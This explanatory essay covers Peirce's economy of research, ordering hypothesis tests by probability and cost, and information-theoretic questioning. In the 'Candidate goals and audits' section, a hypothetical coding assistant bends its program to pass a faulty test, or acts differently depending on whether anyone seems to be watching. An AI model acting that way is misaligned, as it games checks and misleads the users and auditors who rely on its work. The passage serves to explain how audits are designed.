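# The economy of research: choosing which untested hypotheses to pursue

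## Why the order of testing matters

The economy of research is the theory of how to get the most valuable knowledge from limited money, time and effort. Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American scientist, logician and philosopher, named and first formulated the theory in the late 1870s and kept returning to it. People can think of far more explanations for a puzzling fact than they can check, so they have to check some before others and leave many unchecked. The theory concerns what counts as a good reason for testing one explanation before another.

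Peirce complained in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) that "proposals for hypotheses inundate us in an overwhelming flood," while checking any one of them takes a great deal of time, energy and money. He added that whoever spends a year on one hypothesis gives up the ideas that year could have produced elsewhere, a loss economists now call opportunity cost. He had already written in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901) that disproving a single hypothesis fairly often takes the whole working lives of several able people, and that in physics the number of possible hypotheses is sometimes infinite.

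Peirce knew these costs firsthand. He practised chemistry and geodesy (the measurement of the Earth's shape and gravity) to earn a living, although he considered logic his real calling, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Sanders Peirce*. At the US Coast Survey, a federal mapping agency, he was in charge of measuring gravity with pendulums. A pendulum swings faster where gravity is stronger, so careful timing gives the local strength of gravity. One reason he gave for the Survey to continue this work was that pendulums measured the flattening of the Earth at least as reliably as surveying long arcs of its surface, and at far less expense.

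### Three steps of inquiry

Peirce divided inquiry into three steps. The first is abduction, in which an inquirer notices a surprising fact and provisionally adopts a hypothesis that would explain it. Next, in deduction, they work out what else would have to be true if the hypothesis were true. Finally, in induction, they compare those predictions with what happens and keep, revise or drop the hypothesis.

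*Science and Philosophy*, the seventh volume of Peirce's *Collected Papers*, describes a dispute from his own trade that illustrates the steps. European surveyors had begun to use a new kind of pendulum on a tripod, and one of them, Albrecht, got a value for gravity at Berlin that disagreed badly with the astronomer Bessel's earlier value there. At first people blamed a missing correction for air buoyancy. In 1875, General Baeyer of the Prussian survey suspected that the swinging pendulum was rocking its stand and so disturbing its timing.

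That was the abduction. If Baeyer was right, the tripod had to bend enough to account for the disagreement, and the same pendulum had to keep different time on a stiffer stand. Peirce roughly measured the bending at Geneva and found it fully sufficient. Later he swung one pendulum on the tripod and on a support seven times as rigid, and the difference in timing agreed with his calculations.

Some of the leading men in the field had expected otherwise. Hirsch, an authority on timekeepers, called the worry unfounded. Von Oppolzer, who had designed the final form of the tripod, thought serious bending improbable but offered no calculations. A rough measurement was better evidence than either opinion. This is only one case, and the account comes from Peirce, who won the dispute. *Reflections on Peirce's Concepts of Testability and The Economy of Research* (2022) describes the dispute as a step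 in Peirce's move from the laboratory to the philosophy of science.

All the new content in an inquiry enters at the first step. Deduction only makes a hypothesis explicit and induction only evaluates it, as Peirce put it in *A Neglected Argument* (1908). If nobody ever takes up the right explanation, careful testing of the wrong ones will not produce it. Yet the step that carries so much weight asks for very little belief. Abduction "commits us to nothing", Peirce said in *Lowell Lecture VIII*; it only enters a hypothesis on the docket, a court's list of cases waiting for trial. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt read several of Peirce's passages in this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction*: to adopt a hypothesis is to treat it as a worthy candidate for investigation, and not yet as true. (Many later writers use "abduction" for something stronger,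 the inference that the best available explanation is probably correct. Peirce's sense is the weaker one.)

Since Larry Laudan's work in the 1970s, philosophers have distinguished between accepting a hypothesis and pursuing it. Accepting a hypothesis means treating it as if it were true, on the strength of the evidence, while pursuing it means working on it (making it precise, drawing out its consequences, testing it) without having to believe it. At the 1875 meeting where Hirsch and von Oppolzer dismissed the rocking tripod, another committee member, Bruhns, said that the question was well worth investigating, though he supposed that a stiff enough stand would remove the problem for some purposes. He was recommending pursuit, which didn't require him to know how the measurement would come out.

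Pursuitworthiness is the degree to which a hypothesis, theory or experiment deserves work, judged before anyone knows the results. It depends on the alternatives. Fischer (2026) points out in *Scientific Promise* that a fertile theory may not deserve pursuit when other theories are more fertile. A rather barren theory may deserve it when nothing better is available.

### What a good order is worth

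We can calculate how much the order matters with elementary mathematics. The probability of a result is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain) that measures how strongly to expect it, so a fair coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads. The expected value of a gamble is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up over all the results. A toss that pays $10 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of 1/2 × $10 + 1/2 × $0 = $5. Over many tosses, the average payout comes close to $5, so $4 a toss is a good price for anyone who can play often.

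The expected gain from a test is the chance that it exposes a mistake multiplied by the time that mistake would waste. Suppose a test takes one week and has a 1 in 10 chance of exposing a mistake that would otherwise waste fifty weeks. The expected gain is 0.1 × 50 = 5 weeks, five times as long as the test takes, even though the test will find nothing nine times out of ten.

Suppose a fact has ten rival explanations, exactly one of which is true, and each needs a month-long test that never errs. An inquirer who tests them in random order and stops at the first that passes will need (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 months on average. A second inquirer, whose judgement is just good enough to place the true explanation among the first three, with equal chances for each place, will need 2 months on average. With a hundred rivals, the random order takes 50.5 months on average while the second inquirer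 still needs only 2, so good ordering saves more time as the number of rivals grows.

The difference matters more on a fixed budget. If there is only enough money for three tests, testing in random order finds the true explanation with probability 3/10 when there are ten rival explanations and 3/100 when there are a hundred. With unlimited funds, a bad order only wastes time and money, but on a limited budget it may prevent researchers from finding the answer at all.

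Real hypotheses do not come in such tidy lists. Tests err, some cost a thousand times more than others, and the true explanation may not be on the list. Peirce considered the worst case, an endless list, in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*. He argued that we would then do better to give up the search altogether unless we can trust the human mind to guess right before it has tried very many hypotheses. He thought experience supported this trust for guesses about how mechanical forces generally work and about how people and some animals think and feel. Beyond those areas, it was closer to a hope than a finding. He also did not rely on instinct alone to set the order of testing, but considered what a test would cost and how much a failed hypothesis would help with choosing the next one.

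### The backlog in 2026

When Peirce wrote, people had to supply both the ideas and the tests. AI systems now supply many of the ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, described a problem about antibiotic resistance to the company's Co-Scientist system in 2024. His team had spent most of a decade working out the answer but had not yet published it. Within two days the system returned five possible explanations in order of priority, with the team's own hypothesis first.

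A laboratory that had started with such a list and trusted its order might have saved years. But the system's maker chose to report this success, and one success doesn't show how often the top-ranked explanation turns out to be wrong. Someone would still have had to do the experiments. Google DeepMind itself says that ideas are now abundant and fairly cheap to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive in most fields.

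*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about how AI was changing their work. The scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

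These figures show how many scientists think their backlog has grown, not how large the backlogs are. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, and Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, cautioned that this may have brought in too many frequent users of AI. A longer backlog is also a loss only if the hypotheses in it are worth testing. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many deserved consideration. The survey is therefore decent evidence that Peirce's shortage persists, but weaker evidence of how much knowledge is lost because hypotheses wait to be tested.

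The shortage is also uneven across fields. In mathematics, a large number of conjectures does comparatively little harm if the proofs are machine-readable, because a computer can check them against formal rules. But to test a predicted function for a protein, somebody has to make the protein and try it in a living system. The choice of what to test first matters most in fields like this, and there are signs that scientists are not choosing boldly. Gamble reported that about half of those in the survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

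### Candidate goals and audits

People who inspect AI systems also have a backlog of untested hypotheses. Developers train a chatbot rather than writing its goals into it line by line. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the system so that outputs which score well become more frequent. The developers can see what the finished system does, but they have to infer what it is aiming at, if it has any stable aim.

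A candidate goal is a hypothesis, consistent with a trained AI system's observed behaviour, about what the system is aiming at. There are usually several, because training rewards behaviour and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a coding assistant might have been trained with rewards for programs that passed automatic tests. The table gives three candidate goals for this assistant and the behaviour we would expect from each, both on an ordinary task and on a task where the automatic test contains a mistake.

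| Candidate goal | Ordinary task | Task with a faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the user wants | A working program that passes | A correct program, with a warning that the test is wrong |
| Make the tests pass | A working program that passes | A program bent to fit the faulty test |
| Look good to whoever is watching | A working program that passes | Either of these, depending on whether anyone seems likely to notice |

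A thousand ordinary tasks would not separate these three candidates, because they all predict the same behaviour every time. One well-chosen task with a faulty test could separate "do what the user wants" from "make the tests pass". Ruling out "look good to whoever is watching" would require a different experiment that varies whether the assistant has reason to think anyone will check. There are also more than three possible goals. Any record of behaviour is finite, so we can always describe another goal that fits the whole record but predicts different behaviour in an untried situation. Most such goals are silly, and it takes judgement to decide which are not.

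An audit is a search for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours in an AI model. Auditors may question the model, put it in constructed situations, search the data that shaped it or examine the calculations inside it. Peirce's steps apply directly. Odd behaviour suggests a possible goal, and the auditors work out where that goal would visibly change the model's behaviour, then check there. An auditor can spend a week pursuing the hypothesis that a model is deceiving its users without believing it.

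All of this takes skilled people, computing time and access to the model, often with a release date approaching, so auditors will seldom test every candidate they think of. If they have ten candidates, one of them correct, and time to test three, choosing at random gives them a 3 in 10 chance of testing the correct one. Otherwise, they may truthfully report that they found no hidden goal, but only among the three candidates they tested.

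## Cost and likelihood: which hypothesis to test first

Peirce gave his fullest advice on choosing hypotheses in a 1901 essay on the study of ancient history, now part of *Science and Philosophy*. He argued that a hypothesis needs consequences that experience can check, since inquirers who adopt it will test it and most probably discard it. It also has to explain the surprising facts that started the inquiry. Peirce added economy as a third requirement, which he thought just as necessary.

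Peirce wrote that economy depends on the cost of testing the hypothesis, its value in itself and its effect on other projects. The last of these is mostly about how a failed hypothesis helps with the ones tested after it. "Value" is a slightly misleading name, since Peirce listed only reasons to expect the hypothesis to be true under it. He didn't list how much anyone would gain from knowing the answer.

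### Cheap tests

Peirce thought that a hypothesis that takes very few resources to test should be tested early for that reason alone. Even if it is barely admissible, ruling it out leaves fewer hypotheses to consider. His example was the decipherment of cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of the ancient Near East. Early in that work, scholars took up one or two hypotheses that nobody had considered likely, and soon refuted them "with great advantage". He did not say which hypotheses these were or what the advantage was, so the example illustrates his advice but gives it little support.

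In his 1903 Lowell lecture, Peirce advised testing a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test before one that might take a month, even if the quicker one seems a good deal less likely.

Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, finds this order in a famous episode from radio astronomy. In 1964 and 1965, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson kept picking up a faint signal with their antenna, even when they pointed it at empty sky. They turned the antenna towards nearby New York City and found that the city was too weak a source. They evicted the pigeons that had nested in the antenna and washed away the droppings, which made no significant difference. A recent nuclear test in the Pacific was another possible source, but its traces were fading, and only long observation could show that the signal wasn't fading with them. Mohammadian points out that the New York explanation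 was the easiest and cheapest to check and therefore the best one to start with. That judgement about the order doesn't show that Penzias and Wilson ranked the explanations by cost, since people try easy things first for many reasons.

### Instinct and likelihood

Peirce's views on likelihood are less clear, because he seems to have recommended both trusting our hunches and ignoring them. He first argued for trusting them. If physicists had to guess at random, he said, they would have to consider whether a strange result in the laboratory was due to the positions of the planets, or to what the dowager empress had been doing five hours earlier. Science could never have advanced that way, so he concluded that human guesses must be much better than random. He also claimed that on fundamental questions it had seldom taken more than two or three hypotheses "made by clear genius" to reach the right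 one. He called this instinct for truth the sheet-anchor of science, after the spare anchor that sailors relied on in an emergency.

The argument against random guessing is good. The claim about geniuses is much weaker, because we tend to call people geniuses only if they guessed right. Peirce also had to explain away the case of Kepler, who was said to have tried nineteen orbits for Mars. Peirce replied that this was an unfair description of Kepler's work and that the orbit of Mars was not a fundamental question anyway.

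A few sentences later he warned that likelihoods are "treacherous guides". By likelihood he meant how well a hypothesis agrees with what we already think. He conceded that our existing ideas presumably rest on some experience, so following them should save a little effort in the long run. But he thought nothing had wasted more time and money than inquirers becoming so attached to certain likelihoods that they forgot every other consideration. He thought it better to disregard a likelihood, or nearly so, unless it was very solidly grounded. Von Oppolzer's confidence that his tripod could not bend much was one such treacherous likelihood.

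Peirce set a stricter rule for historians. They should let objective probabilities influence which hypothesis they prefer only when those probabilities are very great, ignore slight ones, and disregard merely subjective likelihoods altogether. In the 1903 lecture he imagined a man who claimed to be able to turn lead into gold. Peirce would have replied, "I haven't time to make gold." He insisted that even here the improbability mattered only because it made testing the claim a poor use of his time.

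Mohammadian reconciles trusting instinct with distrusting likelihood by placing them in different phases of abduction. Instinct first supplies a handful of the trillions of explanations someone could imagine, and the inquirer then ranks that handful by economic rules. This removes most of the conflict, but I don't think Peirce kept the phases so far apart.

Peirce included naturalness alongside likelihood in his list of economic considerations. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, he also used instinct to rank hypotheses, telling inquirers to examine first whichever admissible hypothesis seems simplest to the human mind, at least in mechanics and psychology.

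A distinction between kinds of hunch fits his texts better. He trusted dispositions that nearly everyone shares and that long experience has shaped, and he distrusted opinions that a person or a profession has picked up. He thought historians, for example, should begin by supposing that their main witnesses told the truth, because society could not exist without the instinct to believe testimony. But an instinct and a prejudice can feel exactly alike to the person who has them. The subject matter offers some help in deciding when to trust a hunch. Mohammadian quotes an 1898 lecture in which Peirce said that instinct "ceases to give any decided answers" as we go further below the surface of nature. Our ancestors had to judge thrown stones and other people correctly to survive, but their survival didn't depend on being right about atoms.

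### Probability divided by cost

Peirce gave no formula for weighing the cost of testing a hypothesis against its likelihood. The right way to weigh them isn't obvious, though he wrote that, for ancient history at least, the way to combine his criteria was "too obvious for dispute". Under a few assumptions, we can calculate it.

Testing hypotheses in descending order of probability divided by the cost of the test gives the lowest expected total cost. This holds if exactly one hypothesis is true, each has its own test that never errs, and the inquirer stops on finding the true one.

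Suppose hypothesis A has a probability of 0.5 and takes 30 days to test, while B has a probability of 0.1 and takes 3 days. The remaining 0.4 belongs to other hypotheses, which are tested later in either case. Starting with B takes 3 days, followed nine times out of ten by 30 days on A, so the average is 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 days. Starting with A takes 30 days, followed half the time by 3 days on B, so the average is 30 + 0.5 × 3 = 31.5 days. B should go first even though A is five times as likely, because B's probability per day of testing is about 0.033, compared with about 0.017 for A.

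To prove the rule, take any order of testing and pick two neighbours in it. Call their probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their costs in days t₁ and t₂. Let R be the probability that the inquirer gets as far as this pair, which means that every earlier hypothesis was false. The expected number of days spent on the pair is

- R × t₁ + (R − p₁) × t₂ with the first hypothesis in front, and
- R × t₂ + (R − p₂) × t₁ with the second in front.

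Subtracting the top line from the bottom one leaves p₁ × t₂ − p₂ × t₁. This is positive, meaning the first hypothesis should come before the second, exactly when p₁/t₁ is greater than p₂/t₂. Swapping the pair doesn't change the expected time spent on any other test, because the earlier tests come before the pair and the inquirer reaches the later ones with probability R − p₁ − p₂ in either case. Any order that is not descending in p/t must contain two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them reduces the expected time. Repeating this until no such pair is left produces a descending order, and no other order has a lower expected time.

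The rule is well known in search theory, the mathematics of looking for things. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a searcher who opens boxes one at a time to find a target, and who knows how likely each box is to contain it and how long each takes to search. If searching the right box always reveals the target, the searcher should open the boxes in descending order of probability divided by search time. Lidbetter traces this result to an exercise in a 1957 book by Bellman and notes that it is equivalent to a rule for scheduling jobs that Smith published in 1956.

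The rule also quantifies Peirce's "a good deal less" likely. If one test takes 3 days and the other takes 30, the 3-day test should go first if its hypothesis is more than a tenth as likely as the other hypothesis.

In *Optimal Detection Search*, Kadane and Simon let a search cost one amount if it succeeds and another if it fails. Only the cost of failure affects the best order, because the searcher incurs the cost of success just once in any order, at the box that holds the object. If B took 3 days to refute but 60 days to establish, it should still go before A. In the 1902 drafts that include *On the Justification of Abduction*, Peirce similarly wrote that, other things being fairly equal, we should prefer the hypothesis that is easy to disprove if it is false.

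Peirce might still have objected to the probabilities. *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2017) quotes his question about the antecedent probability that matter consists of atoms: "Can we take statistics of a multitude of different universes?" Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, but we have no such records for universes. The 0.5 and 0.1 above can therefore only express somebody's confidence, and he thought such numbers had little value.

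A rough comparison is often enough to apply the rule. In our example, the inquirer only has to judge whether B is at least a tenth as likely as A. Wrongly testing B first also wastes less time than wrongly testing A first. On average, testing B first wastes 1.5 days if B is hopeless and saves 13.5 days if B is as likely as A. So Peirce was right to let cost outweigh likelihood when costs differ widely and likelihoods are uncertain. When all the tests cost about the same, only the likelihoods can settle the order.

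### The least expected prediction

Most hypotheses have many testable consequences, so the inquirer also has to decide which to test first. In the 1901 essay, Peirce advised starting with the prediction that seems least likely to come true. He observed that a single experiment may refute even the most valuable hypothesis but can establish only a trifling one.

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.3 and strictly implies two predictions, one safe and one bold. If the hypothesis were false, the safe prediction would still come true 90% of the time, and the bold one only 10% of the time. Testing the safe prediction therefore has a 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 chance of refuting the hypothesis, compared with 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for the bold one. The bold prediction is also more informative if it comes true, because it raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.3 to about 0.81, while the safe one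 raises it to only about 0.32.

In *The best predictions in experimental biology are critical and persuasive*, Fudge and Turko call for predictions that can both disprove the hypothesis (critical) and convince a sceptic that it has merit (persuasive). In the example, the bold prediction is better on both counts.

Peirce's wording needs correcting for hypotheses that make a result more or less probable rather than certain, because the prediction least likely to come true may then be useless. If a hypothesis and its rivals all give a result a 20% chance, the prediction will probably fail, but we learn nothing about the hypothesis whether it fails or not. Later in the same essay, Peirce more usefully advised looking for consequences that would be very unlikely or surprising if the hypothesis were not true. McLaughlin (2009), in *In Pursuit of Resistance*, reports that Kronz and McLaughlin (2005)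 took this to be Peirce's primary recommendation about evidence.

Peirce's model of this conduct was Mendeleev, the Russian chemist who arranged the elements in a table. Peirce noted that the arrangement was very rough, yet Mendeleev risked being proved wrong by using it to describe gallium, scandium and germanium in detail before chemists had discovered them. Without the table, nobody would have had much reason to expect elements with those properties.

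McLaughlin also argues that all of Peirce's economic advice is best understood as a way to maximise resistance, that is, to give ourselves the greatest opportunity to be proved wrong by the world. This account fits the choice between predictions, but it fits the cuneiform example less well, because those hypotheses were tested first for being quick to dispose of, regardless of how much resistance they met.

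Cost still matters when choosing which prediction to check. Kadane and Simon also treat a search in which each box may independently contain an object, and the searcher stops at the first one found. Exposing a false hypothesis is the same problem, with predictions as the boxes and a failed prediction as the object. By the same swapping argument, the best order ranks predictions by their chance of failing divided by the cost of checking them, highest first. If the hypothesis above is false, the bold prediction is nine times as likely to fail as the safe one, so it should go first unless it costs more than nine times as much to check.

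### Where the rule breaks

A deadline can change whether it is better to test A or B first. An inquirer who has only 30 days and starts with B will have 27 days left, too few to test A, and so has a 0.1 chance of finding the truth. Starting with A gives a 0.5 chance. Wegener (1982), in *The discrete search problem and the construction of optimal allocations*, treats this as a separate problem, in which the searcher maximises the chance of finding the object within a fixed budget. The best plan then depends on which tests fit into the budget together, so it can't be worked out from the ratios alone.

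Real tests can also miss a true hypothesis. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, Ross credits Blackwell with the rule for searches that may overlook the object. At each step, the searcher multiplies each box's current probability by the chance that a look would find the object if it were there, divides by the cost of looking, and searches the box with the highest result. If the 3-day test of B detects a true B only half the time, B's advantage over A disappears. If it detects a true B 80% of the time, B still goes first, but a negative result lowers its probability from 0.1 to about 0.02 rather than to zero. A is then next, and B may be worth testing again later.

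Lidbetter's version of this model assumes that each look is independent of earlier ones. Experiments often violate that assumption, because a repeated test has the same flaws as the original. In the pendulum dispute, Hirsch checked the Swiss tripod for rocking with an extremely sensitive level and saw no movement. He then tried an artificial horizon in the same way and concluded that no doubt remained. The choice of level puzzled Peirce, because a less sensitive one would have had a natural rhythm closer to the pendulum's. If the first instrument was badly suited to detecting the movement, a second with the same defect added very little evidence that the tripod was still.

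In these models a searcher may overlook the object but never "finds" it in the wrong box, whereas a false hypothesis can pass its test. If B's test also passes a false B one time in ten, B will pass with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and only about 53% of those passes will be correct. Stopping at the first success would then be reckless. An unlikely hypothesis that passes a quick test should next be given a more demanding one, preferably of something its rivals would not lead us to expect.

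The simple ratio also goes wrong when tests share work. Let C be a hypothesis with a probability of 0.3 and a 2-day test, which requires an instrument that takes 10 days to build. Building the instrument has no chance of finding the truth by itself, so an inquirer who ranked every task separately would leave it until last. But building and testing together offer 0.3/12 = 0.025 per day, more than A does. Doing both before A takes 12 + 0.7 × 30 = 33 days on average, against 30 + 0.5 × 12 = 36 days for the reverse. Kadane and Simon proved that, when some tasks must precede others, the searcher should find the opening block of tasks with the best ratio, carry it out, and then repeat the process with the remaining tasks. Peirce held, for a related case, that a hypothesis should get preference if the work of testing it has to be done anyway for another. If the instrument were already built, C would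 offer 0.15 per day and should be tested first. A single test may also rule out many hypotheses at once, as a good question does in twenty questions, and separate ratios for each hypothesis leave out this benefit.

When the list of hypotheses is known to be complete, the last remaining one needs no test. Suppose that exactly one of D and E is true. D has a probability of 0.9 and takes 20 days to test, while E has a probability of 0.1 and takes 3 days. D has the higher probability per day of testing, at 0.045 against 0.033, but testing E shows which hypothesis is true in only 3 days. *Optimal Whereabouts Search* similarly proves that when a searcher has a limited budget and may guess at the end, the best plan never includes searching the box that the searcher would guess.

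More often the list of hypotheses is incomplete. Penzias and Wilson went through New York, the pigeons and the nuclear test without success, then heard in a casual conversation about the right explanation, which had not been on their list. Robert Dicke's team had predicted that if the universe began in a hot Big Bang, a faint uniform radiation should remain throughout space.

A missing hypothesis does not change the best order for testing the others, because the proof does not require their probabilities to add up to 1. But it is hard to know when to stop testing and look for new hypotheses. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, that leaves 0.1 for something nobody has thought of. Once A and B have failed, that probability rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and it may be better to spend the next month talking to theorists than testing C. There is no good way to estimate how long a new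 idea will take, so inquirers have to rely on judgement.

Finally, the rule treats a day's delay as equally bad whichever hypothesis is true. A doctor can't assume that when one possible illness is harmless and another gets worse by the hour, and neither can an auditor comparing candidate goals that would do different amounts of damage. If we can quantify the harm per day of delay under each hypothesis, the swapping argument still works once we replace probability with probability times harm. In the example of A and B, A should go first if delay would be more than twice as harmful under A as under B.

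## Caution, breadth and simplicity: preparing for the next hypothesis

Peirce expected most hypotheses to fail, and some failures are far more helpful than others in deciding what to try next. Ranking hypotheses by their probability relative to the resources needed to test them ignores this difference. Peirce therefore included the effect on other projects in his account of economy. As he wrote in *Science and Philosophy*, "we must always consider what will happen when the hypothesis proposed breaks down."

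He named three qualities to look for when choosing a hypothesis, given that it may fail. Caution means splitting a hypothesis into its smallest parts and risking one part at a time. Breadth is the range of phenomena that the hypothesis would explain if it were true. Incomplexity is simplicity, which he valued because researchers learn more when a simple hypothesis fails than when a complex one does.

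### Caution and twenty questions

Peirce explained caution with a parlour game. One player thinks of a well-known object, and the others may ask twenty yes-or-no questions before they guess it. If every question splits the remaining possibilities in half, twenty questions can single out one object among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Peirce reckoned that fewer than a million objects are known to every educated person, so good questioners should always win. He concluded that twenty skilful hypotheses will find what 200,000 stupid ones might miss. Indeed, someone who simply named 200,000 of those 1,048,576 objects would hit the right one only 19% of the time.

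Peirce estimated that physicists would have understood light half a century sooner if they had worked this way. In antiquity, people supposed that sight travels out from the eye to the object and back. Once Römer had shown that light takes about a quarter of an hour to cross the Earth's orbit, anyone could have refuted this by opening their eyes at night, because the stars appear at once. The next problem was what a ray of light consists of. Since that has no yes-or-no answer, Peirce would have broken it into smaller questions that do. The first was whether a ray is the same all along its length, and diffraction, the spreading of light around edges, showed that it isn't. The second was whether a ray is the same on all sides. Testing that would soon have revealed polarisation, which means that a ray can behave differently depending on which way round it is turned.

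That estimate is hard to believe, because Peirce chose the questions when he already knew the answers. Someone who pictures a ray as a thin straight line has no reason to ask about its sides, and there were countless other yes-or-no questions to try. Players of twenty questions start with shared categories, such as living and manufactured things, but in a new science somebody has to invent the categories first.

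### Measuring information in bits

We can measure how much a test is likely to teach. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally probable. If "yes" has probability p and the test never errs, its expected information is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits.

Here log₂ x is the power to which 2 must be raised to give x, so log₂(1/8) = −3. An answer that had probability 1/8 is worth 3 bits, because it shrinks the field to an eighth of its size, the same as halving it three times. The formula averages the worth of the two possible answers. Nelson, Meder and Jones (2018), in *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search*, define information gain more generally as the uncertainty before a test minus the uncertainty after it.

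Suppose there are eight equally probable hypotheses and exactly one is true. Checking one of them yields 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.54 bits of information on average, while a test that shows which half of the set contains the true one yields a full bit. The inquirer needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits to identify the true hypothesis, so halving the set each time takes exactly 3 tests. Checking one at a time takes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7)/8 = 4.375 tests on average, with two sevens because the last hypothesis needs no test. With 1,024 hypotheses, halving takes 10 tests and checking one at a time takes about 512 on average.

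The formula also shows a mistake in Peirce's account. He treated breaking a hypothesis into its smallest parts as the way to halve the possibilities with each test, but this works only if each part is about as likely to be false as true. Suppose a hypothesis has thirteen independent parts, each 95% likely to be true. Testing one part yields 0.29 bits of information. A single test that passes only if all thirteen are true has a 0.95¹³ = 0.51 chance of passing and yields almost a full bit. It would be better to test all thirteen together and look for the false part only if that test fails. Testing parts separately is more useful when they are doubtful.

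### When halving loses

Splitting hypotheses into equal halves can take more tests than necessary when their probabilities are unequal. If four hypotheses have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, splitting them two and two always takes 2 tests. Testing the most likely one first takes an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.5 tests. Peirce was right to want "yes" and "no" to be equally probable, however many objects were on each side.

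With eight equally probable hypotheses, checking one at a time takes 4.375 tests on average, and repeatedly halving the set takes three. Halving therefore saves money only if each halving test costs less than 1.46 times as much as checking one hypothesis. With 1,024 hypotheses, a halving test can cost up to 51 times as much and still save money.

Often no single test can eliminate a whole group of hypotheses. In twenty questions, a player can ask whether the object is alive because the other player knows what it is. A chemist looking for the one active compound among eight can sometimes mix four of them in a flask, but if the compounds interfere with each other, the chemist must test each of the eight separately. The inquirer must then return to ranking hypotheses by probability divided by cost.

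Even when group tests exist, the most informative first test does not always lead to the shortest search on average. Suppose hypotheses A to H are equally probable, and the inquirer can check any one alone or run three group tests: "A, B, C or D?", "E, F or G?" and "A or H?". Starting with "A, B, C or D?" yields one bit of information, but no available test can then split the remaining four better than one against three, so the whole search averages 3.25 tests. Starting with "E, F or G?" yields only 0.95 bits, yet the search averages 3.125 tests, because "A or H?" can then split the other five almost evenly. Nelson and colleagues report a 1976 proof by Hyafil and Rivest that finding the most efficient series of questions is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Looking one step ahead is therefore usually a reasonable compromise, and most people seem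 to make it. *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults* (2019) found in experiments that both children and adults mostly chose questions for their immediate effect, even though the game rewarded planning.

Errors do more damage than any of this. If a halving test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, its expected information drops from 1 bit to 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits, slightly less than an infallible check on one hypothesis out of eight provides. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the extreme case with a game about famous people. "Is this person European?" and "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" both split the candidates fairly evenly. In this example, the first question is worth 0.80 bits and the second 0.01, because few of us could answer the second even if we knew who the person was.

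A wrong answer can also rule out the truth for good. *A 20-Questions-Based Binary Spelling Interface for Communication Systems* describes a version of the game, named after the mathematicians Rényi and Ulam, in which the answerer may lie a fixed number of times. If one lie is allowed in q questions, each object can produce q + 1 patterns of answers, one with no lie and q with a lie in one place. No two objects can share a pattern, so 1,048,576 objects and 24 questions would require about 26.2 million patterns, but only 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, exist. The players therefore need at least 25 questions, five more than with an honest answerer.

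*Synthetic versus analytic approaches to protein and DNA structure determination* concludes that scientists should weigh how many possible structures a constraint eliminates against how sure they are that it eliminates only wrong ones.

### How well people and language models ask

Young children barely use halving. *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* reports a study in which about 95% of preschoolers' questions and 83% of second graders' questions named a single object ("Is it the apple?"). In other studies, 80% of fifth graders' questions were about a feature that several objects shared.

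Adults are good at recognising an informative question. In *Searching large hypothesis spaces by asking questions*, Cohen and Lake (2016) showed 25 people partly finished games in which the answer could be any of 1,000 objects, and asked them to rank six possible next questions. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.78 with expected information gain. The correlation was only 0.37 for a model that ignored the earlier answers, so people were not just favouring stock questions. However, ranking questions supplied by someone else is easier than thinking of good ones.

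Carrying out a halving strategy is harder still. In *Cognitive cost and information gain trade off*, Binder, Jones and colleagues (2021) analysed an Alexa game in which players guess a number from 1 to 100 and hear "higher", "lower" or "correct". Over 198,487 guesses, people gained an average of 1.00 bits per guess. Simulated random guessing gained 0.81 bits and perfect halving 1.22, which is more than 1 because there are three possible answers. People did worse when the remaining range was wide or when finding its midpoint took awkward arithmetic. The average for people somewhat overstates how well they play, because the researchers discarded every game with a guess outside the possible range, and those games contained almost half of all guesses.

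Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also play the game less well than their knowledge of it would suggest. Choudhury and colleagues' method has a model list candidate objects, discard any that contradict earlier answers, propose several questions and ask the one with the highest estimated information gain. The table gives results for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which had twenty questions to identify each of 100 animals.

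| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals identified |
|---|---|
| Plain request for an informative question | 45% |
| Most even split of the listed candidates | 83% |
| Highest estimated information gain | 93% |
| Same candidate questions, but the model picks by its own judgement | 70% |
| Highest estimated gain, without discarding contradicted candidates | 25% |

The last row is the most instructive: when the model had lost track of which candidates were still possible, calculating information gain hurt its performance.

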